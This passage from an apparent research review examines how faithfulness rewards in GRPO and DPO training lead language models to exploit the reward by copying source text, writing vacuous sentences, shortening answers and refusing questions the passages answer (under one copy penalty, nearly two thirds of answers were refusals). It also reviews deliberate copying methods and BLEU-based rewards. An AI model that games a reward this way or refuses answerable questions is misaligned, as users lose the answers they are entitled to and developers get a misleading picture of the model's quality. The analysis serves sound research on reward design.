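where β is the weight of the penalty. Take two answers of five sentences that the starting model finds equally likely, one with every sentence supported and one with four. Their rewards differ by 0.2, and with β at 0.04, the optimal model prefers the fully supported answer by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, even if it consists of quotations. With β ten times as large, the factor is only 1.6, but an honest improvement in the model's own sentences gets the same smaller push.

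Pham and colleagues conclude that no other value of β would help, though they didn't train with any other than 0.04 and zero. An older experiment fits their argument. Roit and colleagues trained their summarizer with a weaker and a stronger KL penalty. The stronger one reduced the gain in faithfulness with human raters from 29 points to 12, the rise in coverage from 6 points to 3, and the loss of length from 4 words to between one and two. The benefit and the side effects shrank together. (The comparison isn't clean, because they also changed how the model sampled its summaries.)

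The KL runs on the Llama models contain the best evidence that the reward does more than encourage copying. On ExpertQA, a dataset of specialist-written questions not used in training, a separate judge model found 27.3 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences unsupported before training and 22.5 percent after. Answers became slightly longer, refusals became rarer, and the copy share rose by only three points. This error rate excludes copied sentences, so more copying cannot lower it directly. Copying could lower it indirectly if the model copied the claims it would otherwise have got wrong, but the number of supported authored sentences per answer also rose a little. Here an ordinary faithfulness reward seems to have made the model's own writing somewhat more reliable.

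Such clean cases were rare. Pham and colleagues count a model as taking a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than three points, or if answers become more than 15 percent shorter. By this rule, models trained with the KL and copy penalties took a shortcut in about nine out of ten combinations of model and dataset. The rule is strict, and when the researchers included a third baseline and raised the margin to ten points, the number of flagged results fell from 55 to 29 out of 60.

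The copy penalty keeps the KL penalty and also subtracts λ times the copy share from the reward. λ is set to the gap s_c − s_a so that, by the equation, a copied sentence gets no more reward than an authored one. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071. Copying fell to 11.8 percent, but the model declined to answer 64.5 percent of the ASQA questions.

A refusal scores well under this rule because it copies almost nothing and the checker usually accepts it. Nearly two thirds of the answers behind the reward of 92.0 in the table were refusals. If refusals earned nothing, that reward could not exceed 36. Across all models and datasets, 47 percent of the refusals under the copy penalty were to questions that the passages answered at least in part.

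GRPO's standardization probably helps explain why such a small copy penalty had such a large effect. If all eight answers to a question are fully supported, their rewards differ only in the copy penalty. GRPO divides those differences by the group's standard deviation, which turns differences of a hundredth or two into advantages of ordinary size. Training then strongly reinforces the answer that copies least, whatever it contains.

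The copy penalty did less damage to Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the five datasets, that model's copy share fell from 38 to 16 percent, its authored error rate fell from 17.9 to 12.2 percent, and the number of supported sentences it wrote itself rose from 1.06 to 1.41 per answer. However, its answers became a fifth shorter, and its exact match score on ASQA dropped seven points. Some developers might accept those losses in exchange for the gains, so we can't conclude that the penalty fails for every model.

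### Learning from pairs of answers

A model can also learn to exploit the reward through direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips GRPO's repeated sampling and scoring. DPO uses pairs of answers that the starting model has already written and trains the model to prefer the better one, here the one with the larger share of supported sentences. After DPO, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share was about 15 points higher, at 53.4 percent, and its answers were a quarter shorter.

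Pham and colleagues then repeated the training with pairs of answers whose copy shares differed by no more than two points and whose lengths differed by at most one sentence. If DPO had only been training the model to prefer the answer with more quotation, this should have stopped the increase in copying, but the copy share still rose by six points.

A likely explanation is that the better-supported answer in each pair was also closer to the passages in ways that the five-word rule misses, as the checker's preference for close paraphrase suggests. A model that learns to stay close to the passages will sometimes repeat five words in a row. Balancing the pairs for verbatim overlap removed a good part of the incentive to copy but not all of it, so cleaning the training data this way may not fully prevent copying. The balanced run gained 3.3 points of reward and lost less than two points of exact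 match, with no more refusals or vacuous sentences than before.

### One advantage for the whole answer

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so whether a sentence becomes more likely depends on the rest of the answer too. Suppose a group has two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and scores 1. The second has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and scores 2/3. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely. The second answer would also have scored 1 if it had left out its unsupported sentence, so the reward can also favor writing less.

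Pham and colleagues counted how often this happens in answers they sampled before training. They call an authored sentence *grounded* if the passages support it and it isn't vacuous. The table covers only sentences in answers that scored above or below their group's average, because GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the others. The figure for all authored sentences combines the three rows beneath it.

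| Kind of sentence | Number sampled | Made more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 38,106 | 72% |
| All authored | 112,120 | 61% |
| Authored, grounded | 72,765 | 75.5% |
| Authored, vacuous | 21,344 | 59% |
| Authored, unsupported | 18,011 | 21% |

GRPO reinforces copied and grounded sentences almost equally often, and Pham and colleagues attribute the model's failure to steer away from copying to the whole-answer advantage. But GRPO reinforces grounded sentences slightly more often, so this comparison can't explain why copying increases. The combined row, which covers all the sentences a model writes itself, can explain the increase. Such a sentence may turn out grounded, vacuous or unsupported, and on average GRPO makes it more likely 61 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a copied sentence. Copying is reinforced more often because it avoids the risk of writing an unsupported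 sentence.

Scoring each sentence separately doesn't remove that difference. When Pham and colleagues tried it without a test for copying, all four models copied more than before on all five datasets. The whole-answer advantage makes the training signal less precise, but the deeper cause of copying is that quotations earn full credit. Pham and colleagues therefore propose a reward that gives no credit for quotations.

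### Why one-sentence summaries changed less

Roit and colleagues used a very similar reward in 2023, and coverage, which counts single words that also occur in the article, rose by only six points. The contrast with the 34-point jump in Qwen's copy share is smaller than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. Copied runs in Roit and colleagues' summaries were so short that density stayed below 1 even after training, so a rule that requires five consecutive words would have counted very little of their text as copied.

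The KL penalty probably explains much of the remaining contrast. Roit and colleagues always used one, and the big jump occurred without one. With the penalty, Qwen's copy share on ASQA barely moved and its answers became 18 percent shorter. Roit and colleagues' summaries also became 18 percent shorter with their weaker penalty. The matching figures are a coincidence, but in both cases the models avoided errors mostly by leaving things out.

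Whether a model learns to copy also depends on the starting model, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. A summarizer trained on XSum hardly ever copies a whole sentence from the article, but Qwen3.5-9B did so regularly.

Roit and colleagues also trained on summaries of Reddit posts, where the starting model already copied longer runs of text, and density rose only from 3.9 to 4.1. The classifier had accepted 94 percent of those summaries before training, which left little reward to gain, so the small rise is weak evidence against a strong pull toward copying.

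### Evidence from other groups

The tendency to write less has the strongest independent support. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a stricter reward, 1 if every sentence of an answer is supported and 0 otherwise. On FACTS Grounding, a test of long answers based on a document, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 46 to 86 percent, while the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 9.7 to 4.6. The second model, a Llama distilled from DeepSeek's R1, showed nearly the same pattern. In early runs, its answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and the researchers had to penalize very short ones.

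A rough calculation suggests that shortening answers alone would produce more than half of the improvement under such a reward. If errors occur independently and each factual sentence has a 92 percent chance of being supported, 46 percent of answers with 9.7 factual sentences would be flawless, compared with 69 percent of answers with 4.6. The rest of the improvement requires each sentence to be more likely to be supported. Wang and colleagues did not measure copying, so their results don't show whether the model quoted more or wrote more carefully.

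Some developers now include a safeguard from the start. For example, *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) adds a second reward for answers that contain at least as many pieces of information as the starting model's.

Models also write empty but true sentences when they have no passage to copy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded for accurate and detailed answers from memory added correct general statements that had little to do with the question, and a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's in only 36.9 percent of comparisons. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of long answers from every method that answers at length, and one widely applicable type of reward rose with the number of such claims. Both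 rewards concern factuality, and the second also counted the claims in an answer, which explains why padding raised the reward there and brevity raised it for Pham and colleagues.

There is less independent evidence of copying itself. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a model can raise its citation score by copying search results verbatim, but only as an example of what its scoring rules can suppress. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) raises the concern that the model would return the supplied text as its long answer. A reward for length, added as a precaution, made no significant difference to performance. The reward judged the long answer only indirectly, however, so the model may have had less to gain from copying.

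Models also copy heavily without any faithfulness reward. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems buried in long texts and examined the reasoning they wrote before answering. All seven copied more as the texts grew longer. Pham and colleagues used one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, in their main experiment. On the longest prompts, more than half of the ten-word sequences in its reasoning were copied word for word from the prompt. A high copy share in a trained model therefore shows little about the reward's effect unless we also know how much the model copied on the same questions before training.

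## The case for copying as the safer way to answer

Copying is a fault only if the reader wanted something other than the source's wording. A nurse who looks up the maximum dose of a drug, or a lawyer who needs to know when a tenant may end a lease, probably wants the exact sentence from the guideline or the contract. A paraphrase adds little and might turn "at least six hours apart" into "every six hours".

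Quotations are also easier to check. A computer can confirm a quotation by searching the document for it, but checking a paraphrase means judging whether two differently worded statements agree, which people do slowly and automatic checkers get wrong at times. Long and colleagues are especially concerned about rare diseases, where doctors may not know enough to spot an unfaithful answer and patients often consult a chatbot without a doctor.

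Advocates of copying can therefore accept everything Pham and colleagues measured and still deny that the reader loses by it.

### Quotation as evidence

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters. It read web pages from Google Search, answered in its own words and added a quotation as evidence. The software restricted the quotation to exact text from the page, so the model could not misquote. Readers can check a short quotation much faster than a linked page.

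Human raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80 percent of a set of Google queries and 67 percent of a set of Reddit questions asking for explanations. Those figures rose to 90 and 80 percent when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

GopherCite kept the quotation separate from the answer, so the model could still combine and explain information. Later researchers encouraged models to quote within the answer itself, at first from memory rather than from a document in the prompt. *According to* (2023) tested instructions such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." With these instructions, ChatGPT quoted Wikipedia as much as before or more, and its accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

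In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues trained models to copy more from Wikipedia. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much of each answer matched Wikipedia in runs of at least 25 characters, and used DPO to train the model toward the answers that matched more. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the matching share rose from 34.9 to 54.5 percent. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in the NBA, the original model answered LeBron James. The trained model gave the correct answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in wording partly taken from Wikipedia.

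The answers didn't become shorter, probably because the researchers had paired only answers of similar length. The faithfulness reward that Pham and colleagues studied had no such control for length.

### Training a model to copy its source

Long and colleagues applied the idea to source texts in the prompt. They began with RAGTruth's human labels for 839 questions, each answered by six models. Models with higher coverage and density had fewer words marked as unfaithful. Six models are a small sample, and those that copied more may have differed in other ways. But Pham and colleagues found much stronger evidence of the same pattern in sentence-level labels from the same collection.

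They then devised three ways of prompting a model to copy. In the strictest, the model picks out complete sentences from the passages and puts them in a sensible order, adding nothing. In the second, it may also write transitions of up to 15 words between the extracts. In the third, one copy of the model drafts an answer, another criticizes it, and the first revises. This continues for up to five rounds, or until the draft reaches 0.99 on a copying score:

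score = 0.6 × coverage + the smaller of 0.4 and (fourth root of density ÷ 4)

The copied bridge summary, with a coverage of 1 and a density of 10, would score 1, while the reworded one would score 0.59. To reach 0.99, an answer must take at least 98 percent of its words from the passages and have a density of about six. Revision is therefore a more flexible procedure than extraction, but its target is almost as strict.

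The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on RAGTruth. MiniCheck and AlignScore check faithfulness automatically. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, here the old and small GPT-2. High values often indicate awkward prose. The baseline is a prompt that tells the model to base its answer strictly on the passages.

| Method | MiniCheck | AlignScore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
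| Baseline | 69.6 | 63.4 | 19.5 |
| Ordered extracts | 91.3 | 72.0 | 65.6 |
| Linked extracts | 89.4 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| Revision | 82.2 | 74.6 | 18.5 |

Extraction made the text far less fluent, and the transitions, which were meant to help, made it slightly less fluent still. Revision avoided this loss of fluency while keeping part of the gain in faithfulness. The effect on fluency depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, linked extracts had a lower perplexity than the baseline (17.8 against 26.2).

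The higher checker scores are weak evidence, since checkers accept almost anything copied. In a separate, more informative comparison, Long and colleagues had another model judge pairs of answers for two kinds of error: changing a fact from the passages, and forcing a connection between unrelated facts. For three of the four models they tested on RAGTruth, linked extracts ranked last of the five methods at avoiding false connections. The short transitions were the only sentences the model wrote itself, so they are the likely source of these errors. That supports the argument for copying, but it also shows that joining accurate quotations can produce a false statement.

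For training, the researchers used 365 questions with passages. DeepSeek-V3 answered each one in six ways, three of them with the copying prompts. The researchers filtered the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, and a judge model chose the best. When they knew the right answer, they added it to the end of the winning response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses. They then used DPO to train smaller models to prefer the winning response, with about five pairs per question.

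The result is called CopyPasteLLM. Its best-known score comes from the counterfactual part of FaithEval, which tests how faithfully a model follows a given text. Each passage in this part supports a false answer, which the model must give. The version based on Llama-3-8B scored 92.8 percent. The best rival, Context-DPO, scored 80.2 percent after training on 18,000 examples.

### How much the copying contributed

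That 12.6-point lead overstates the method's advantage, because 241 of CopyPasteLLM's 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but the model had still trained on others of the same kind. Context-DPO had trained on a different dataset, ConFiQA, and it beat CopyPasteLLM by five to eight points on the three parts of ConFiQA that contain false passages.

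It is fairer to compare CopyPasteLLM with other methods that, like it, were not trained on ConFiQA. It beat the best of them by five to nine points on Llama-3-8B, which is still impressive for so little training data.

FaithEval's accuracy test also doesn't measure quotation, because the model receives the passage, the question and a list of options, and replies with a single letter. Training on copied answers evidently changed which source the model relied on, even when it couldn't copy.

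Long and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and ConFiQA to test which parts of the training mattered. The model did worse when they left the copied answers out of the training data, so copying contributed. When they kept the copied answers but stopped adding right and wrong answers at the end, accuracy often fell close to that of the starting model. The model still mentioned the right answer more often than it chose it. Copied text alone was therefore not enough to make the model choose the answer given in the passage.

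Although the Llama-3-8B version of CopyPasteLLM was trained to copy, it borrowed no more text than Llama-3-8B did with the baseline prompt, and mainly wrote less of its own. When asked to reason step by step, CopyPasteLLM wrote a median of 126 tokens (words or parts of words) with a coverage of 0.84, while the baseline wrote 199 tokens with a coverage of 0.55. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 106 borrowed tokens and 20 new ones for CopyPasteLLM, against 110 borrowed and 89 new for the baseline.

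Copying as much as possible would not have worked either. Long and colleagues also tested CoCoLex, a method for legal text that steers a model toward copying as it writes. It reached a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, which means it reproduced long stretches of the passages. But its responses contained the expected FaithEval answer only 17.9 percent of the time, about half as often as CopyPasteLLM's.

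### Accurate sentences that mislead together

An exact quotation can still give the reader a false impression. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, examined 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made entirely of extracts from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Two annotators read each summary and found at least one problem in 30.3 percent of the summaries.

One article about trash on Mount Everest reported that most climbers fail to reach the summit but leave their trash behind, and that an Indian army team therefore planned to collect some of it. One system kept the sentence about failing to reach the summit, dropped the one about trash, and continued with "That's why" and the army's plan, so its summary implied that the army was going because climbers fail. Another system, which extracted parts of sentences, produced a summary implying that more than 200 climbers had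 died cleaning up the trash, when they had actually died trying to climb the mountain.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar phrase has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A connecting word or fragment lacks its context | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |
| A pronoun or similar phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A connecting word or fragment creates a false link | 1.1% |

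Only the last two are unfaithful in the strict sense that the article doesn't support the summary, and together they affect at most 5 percent of the summaries. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite earlier studies that found about 30 and 42 percent of abstractive summaries of the same kind of article to be unfaithful, though those studies used different definitions and older models. Extraction was still much safer than rewording, at least with the systems of that period.

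The number of problems also depends on how a system selects its sentences. Taking the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems, because neighbouring sentences usually keep their context. Two systems that chose extracts for their overlap with the reference summary, often from the middle of the article, caused the most. A reward for such overlap could therefore encourage misleading extracts.

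Some of these errors are easy to repair. The researchers wrote a simple program that replaced a misleading pronoun or phrase with the name or description it stood for in the article, and it corrected 16 of the 28 cases they tried. But a system that edits its quotations can make mistakes in the edits, so it loses some of the certainty that made quotation attractive.

Automatic checkers are little help here. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tested five existing measures. The best had a correlation of only 0.37 with the human judgements, and the others were close to useless. The faithfulness reward in Pham and colleagues' experiments scores each sentence on its own, so it misses errors that come from how sentences are combined. Every sentence of the first Everest summary is in the article, so the summary would probably get full marks.

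### When the source is false

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) built the counterfactual part of *FaithEval* from deliberately false passages. For each of 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions, they had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. They told the model being tested to use only the information provided, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the passage.

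GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, answered 96.3 percent of the questions correctly without a passage. When the passage supported a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5 percent of the time. People could find the expected answer in 95 percent of a sample of the passages, so unclear writing doesn't explain the drop.

So a score of 92.8 percent means that CopyPasteLLM nearly always gave the answer supported by the invented science. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests that includes FaithEval, treats FaithEval as a test of adherence to the given context, not of truth. The model can have chosen the true answer on at most 7.2 percent of these questions. The ordinary Llama-3-8B scored 66.5 percent in Ming and colleagues' tests, so it may have chosen the true answer on up to 33.5 percent.

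A good reply to this objection is that developers put documents in a prompt precisely because the model's memory may be out of date or lack the information. When a new guideline halves the recommended dose of a drug, it contradicts what the model learned, just as a fabricated passage would, and the model often can't tell the two apart. If the instructions say to use only the passage, a model that substitutes its own belief is disobeying them. The counterfactual questions use absurd claims to check that the model is following the passage and not its memory.

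Long and colleagues also tested their models on unaltered passages, and learning to trust false passages evidently did not make the models less accurate on sound ones. Averaged over three models and four sets of questions, accuracy rose from 90.3 to 95.7 percent with training. The gain was small on 20,000 biomedical questions from PubMedQA, where the models already did well before training. It was largest on harder ConFiQA questions that require several steps of reasoning, where Mistral-7B went from 71.2 to 91.9 percent.

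These results don't test judgement, however, because a model that believes a true passage will give the true answer. Long and colleagues did not test whether their model could recognize an unreliable passage, and their own analysis gives some reason to doubt that it could. Training barely changed the model's internal activity for words from the passage, but it considerably changed the activity for words the model would have produced without one. The researchers infer that training reduced the model's confidence in its own knowledge rather than improving its reading of the passage. If that is right, it weakens the confidence a model would need to notice that a passage is wrong.

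Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making models more factual can make them less faithful to the text they are given.

An answer can quote a real source and still be false. When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3 percent of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.2 percent truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so the true answer is hard to support for a system that must quote its evidence.

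A quotation can also be accurate but selective, for example if it comes from one striking study and the reader never learns that other studies failed to replicate it. Restricting the system to trusted sources would help, but even Wikipedia contains errors, and no list of approved sources covers every question.

Pham and colleagues note that a copied sentence is as reliable as its source. For an advocate of copying, this is partly an advantage, because a reader who sees the quotation and its source can trace an error to the page. But someone has to be responsible for the quality of the pages. A hospital that maintains its own guidelines can do this, but the operator of a chatbot that searches the open web cannot do it in the same way. Long and colleagues warn that their method may repeat biased or incorrect material word for word, and they recommend human oversight.

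### Copying by choice and copying by accident

Pham and colleagues told their models to answer in their own words, but the reward led one model to copy anyway. Long and colleagues deliberately selected for copying. The resulting text may look similar, but a developer who chooses copying can also decide which other qualities to protect. Long and colleagues filtered their training answers for relevance and fluency, and Zhang, Marone and colleagues kept paired answers similar in length. Pham and colleagues' experiment with plain GRPO had no such safeguards, and the answers became far shorter.

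A developer who has chosen copying can also tell readers about it, and readers must know that a passage is a quotation to use it as evidence. GopherCite displayed its quotations separately. Long and colleagues' copying prompts do not ask for quotation marks, so readers of those answers cannot tell which words come from the source. A simple text search could highlight them, much as the coverage measure already does. Accidental copying is likely to reach readers unmarked because nobody planned for it.

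When copying is a deliberate choice, developers can also limit it to the questions it suits. PubMedQA includes 1,000 questions that experts answered from research abstracts. The experts agreed at once on some, which suggests that the evidence was clear, but disagreed at first on others and had to negotiate an answer. On the clear questions, the Llama-3-8B version of CopyPasteLLM scored 86.9 percent, against 75.5 percent for the same model with the baseline prompt. On the disputed ones, the scores were 51.3 and 48.9 percent, and the version based on Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse than its baseline. Long and colleagues explain that the abstract for a disputed question may contain no decisive passage for the model to copy.

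## The case for rewarding closeness to a good reference answer

Developers who reward closeness to a reference answer keep that answer out of the prompt, so the model must produce the facts and the wording itself. Advocates expect this method to make models more accurate without teaching them to copy.

The method works only if a crude count of shared words can separate good answers from bad ones. Among the three bridge summaries, ROUGE-1 ranked the unfaithful one first, partly because it mentioned San Francisco, as the reference answer did. That detail was true, though it wasn't in the source text. When a question comes without a source text, there is no faithfulness to judge, and agreement with a correct reference answer may be a reasonable sign of factuality.

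### What shared words can detect

Chang and colleagues tested this on about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. They had strong language models write reference answers, then checked how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was also the one the voter had preferred. With five reference answers per question, the two agreed 74.2 percent of the time. Always picking the longer answer agreed 65.1 percent of the time. A reward model, which learns from large numbers of human judgements to predict which answers people like, did only slightly better than BLEU. (The paper gives the figure for its 27-billion-parameter reward model as 75.6 percent in one place and 77.6 in another.)

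One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The reference answer had a heading for each language and gave the figure as about 6.1 billion. The answer that the voter preferred also had language labels and contained "6.1". It scored 0.18 on BLEU, against 0.10 for the other answer. BLEU can't check a population figure, but a correct answer to this question has to contain certain strings, and a wrong one will probably lack some of them.

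This works only if the reference answers are good. A single reference answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72 percent agreement. One from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9 percent, worse than picking the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stronger than most of the other models, but its reference answers gave only 69.5 percent, probably because they averaged 4.5 times the length of the answers being compared. BLEU also did poorly in mathematics, where people can write the same correct result in many ways.

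### Training on BLEU

The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four instruction-following tests, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Fine-tuning here means training the model to reproduce the reference answers word by word.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 |
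| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 |

BLEU came close to the reward model and can score an answer up to 48 times faster, though scoring is only a small part of training. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs, the other in 52.5 percent.

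When the researchers gave both methods the same number of updates, fine-tuning scored slightly higher than BLEU, and almost four points higher for the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Comparing one pass of each favors BLEU, because a pass of GRPO involves far more updates than a pass of fine-tuning. The researchers caution that no comparison of two such different methods is strictly fair. Still, training with the BLEU reward doesn't seem to have extracted more from the reference answers than plain imitation did.

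The factuality results are the important ones for fabrication. A program called VeriScore split each answer into checkable claims and searched the web for support. Precision is the percentage of claims for which it found support. The combined score also accounts for whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Questions | Measure | Fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
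| FreshQA | Precision | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| FreshQA | Combined | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | Precision | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| LongFact | Combined | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | Precision | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| AskHistorians | Combined | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest precision on all three sets of questions and the highest combined score on two. Its answers on LongFact and AskHistorians also contained more claims than either rival's, so it didn't achieve its precision by saying less, as models trained on a faithfulness reward often did. The prompt contained no source text to copy. This is the best evidence that a reward tied to a reference text can favor accuracy without favoring copying.

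But the researchers did not test the starting model the same way, so we don't know whether training on BLEU reduced the share of unsupported claims or only did less harm than the other methods. The differences on AskHistorians are also small for a sample of 100 questions, and VeriScore makes mistakes. For example, when asked the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. VeriScore rejected the claim that Tanaka was still alive in October 2023 but accepted the claim that she was the world's oldest living person.

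There is little sign that training with BLEU teaches a model to copy the reference answers by memorizing them. After training, 27 percent of the seven-billion-parameter model's answers began with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1 percent of the reference answers contained the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit already latent in Qwen. The model also did about as well on creative tasks as the one trained with a reward model, which suggests that using a single reference answer per prompt didn't narrow its writing much.

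### A less favorable test of the same reward

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and BLEU, as a baseline for a method of their own. Their average covers five benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.3 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 37.3 |
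| GRPO with key terms and style checks | 39.8 |

The method in the last row tries to reward what matters in a reference answer and ignore the rest. First, a language model lists the points that a good answer to the question must address. For each point, it then picks out key terms of one or two words from the reference answer, which together make up about 15 percent of its text. During training, a program finds those terms in the model's output and compares their order with the order in the reference answer:

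score for a point = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer sequence

Suppose the terms for one point are "1937", "four years" and "eleven men". An answer that uses each of them once, in that order, scores 3 ÷ 3, or 1. An answer that goes through all three twice has six terms, only three of which can be matched, so it scores 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. The content reward is the average over all the points. For the style reward, short programs, also written by the language model, check features such as length and formatting. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

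The order and repetition of key terms matter a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of key terms present, a three-billion-parameter model learned to write extremely long answers that included as many of them as possible. Its average score was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method, and was no better than the 18.1 achieved with no content reward.

They also give an example of what BLEU can miss. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the BLEU-trained three-billion-parameter model said no, and then described an announcement in October 2021 about a new brand name. An answer like this can share most of its words with a correct one, because the difference between "yes" and "no" is a single word. (The model trained with a reward model got this question wrong too.)

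The two papers disagree less about BLEU than their averages suggest. The averages can't be compared directly, because the benchmarks differ and Jiang and colleagues average a score out of ten with four percentages. But both teams used Arena-Hard, with the same judge and opponent model. On that benchmark, BLEU brought Qwen2.5-7B to 44.1 percent in Jiang and colleagues' study and only 29.3 percent in Chang and colleagues'. BLEU looks weak in the newer study because scores with the other rewards rose more. Training with the reward model reached 53.5 percent there, against 29.8 percent in the older study. Jiang and colleagues used a newer reward model and fine-tuned for three passes instead of one.

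The choice of training examples probably also explains part of the gap. Chang and colleagues trained on the instructions for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, whereas Jiang and colleagues took a random sample. In a smaller experiment by Chang and colleagues with 1,000 instructions, training on the hardest ones gave an average score of 45.3, random ones 40.7, and the easiest ones 33.4, which was slightly below the starting model's score. Hard and random examples therefore differed by 4.6 points, while BLEU trailed the reward model by not quite six in the newer study.

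The reference answers also differed. Jiang and colleagues took all of theirs from GPT-4o-mini, while the older study mixed human and chatbot writing. When Chang and colleagues replaced that mixture with answers from a single model, the average fell from 45.3 to 42.9 with o4-mini and to 34.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely above the starting model. BLEU can therefore be a good reward, but only with well-chosen examples and reference answers of about the right length. In both studies, fine-tuning Qwen for long enough on the same reference answers worked at least as well.

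The reward seems to generalize better than fine-tuning in one respect. Jiang and colleagues measured how much outputs overlapped with reference answers, both on training prompts and on new ones. Fine-tuning produced more overlap than their key-term reward on the training prompts but less on the new ones, as one would expect if the fine-tuned model had memorized some of the wording. The reward covers only a few key terms, so the model can phrase the rest differently.

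### Reference answers with bad habits

In both of these studies, people or chatbots wrote the reference answers in response to the prompts. Summarization researchers usually took their reference summaries from news sites, and an overlap reward encourages a model to write the way those texts do. It favors extraction on CNN/Daily Mail, where the reference summaries consist mostly of excerpts from the article, and fabrication on XSum.

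XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and treats the rest as the article. A journalist who has given a person's first name or the year of an election in the opening has no reason to repeat it. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 of these reference summaries, 76.9 percent contained something the rest of the article didn't support. In a separate study by Roit and colleagues, raters judged only 23.6 percent of 100 reference summaries fully supported. A model that earned a perfect overlap reward by reproducing these summaries would therefore be unfaithful to the article about three times out of four.

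The journalists' additions are presumably true. A model that learns to add such details usually gets them wrong, because it lacks the journalist's knowledge. Maynez and colleagues checked the unfaithful summaries of four systems against Wikipedia and web searches, and even for the best system about nine in ten were false. These systems had learned by imitation rather than from a reward, but an overlap reward also trains a model to match the reference. A chatbot can learn the same habit from reference answers that contain facts it doesn't know.

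Removing the bad reference summaries does not help much. Roit and colleagues used their entailment classifier to discard the 40 percent of XSum's training summaries that it labeled unsupported, then trained the same model on the rest. The raters judged 31.3 percent of its summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3 percent without the filter, a difference within the margin of error. Their faithfulness reward, which did not use the reference summaries, raised the figure to 56.6 percent.

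Overlap also correlates only weakly with faithfulness across individual summaries. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between ROUGE-1 and human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for an entailment classifier. For factuality, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.26.

### How ROUGE failed as a reward

Researchers tried overlap rewards in summarization years before anyone applied them to chatbots. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a summarizer for CNN/Daily Mail with ROUGE as the reward. It had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of all their models (ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order). But human raters, five for each of 100 summaries, found its summaries the least readable. Mixing the reward with ordinary imitation of the reference summaries fixed the readability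 problem and still gave a higher ROUGE score than imitation alone.

Pasunuru and Bansal used the same mixture in all their reinforcement learning. This may be another reason they saw no increase in copying, since the imitation part of the training kept the model's copying close to the level in the reference summaries.

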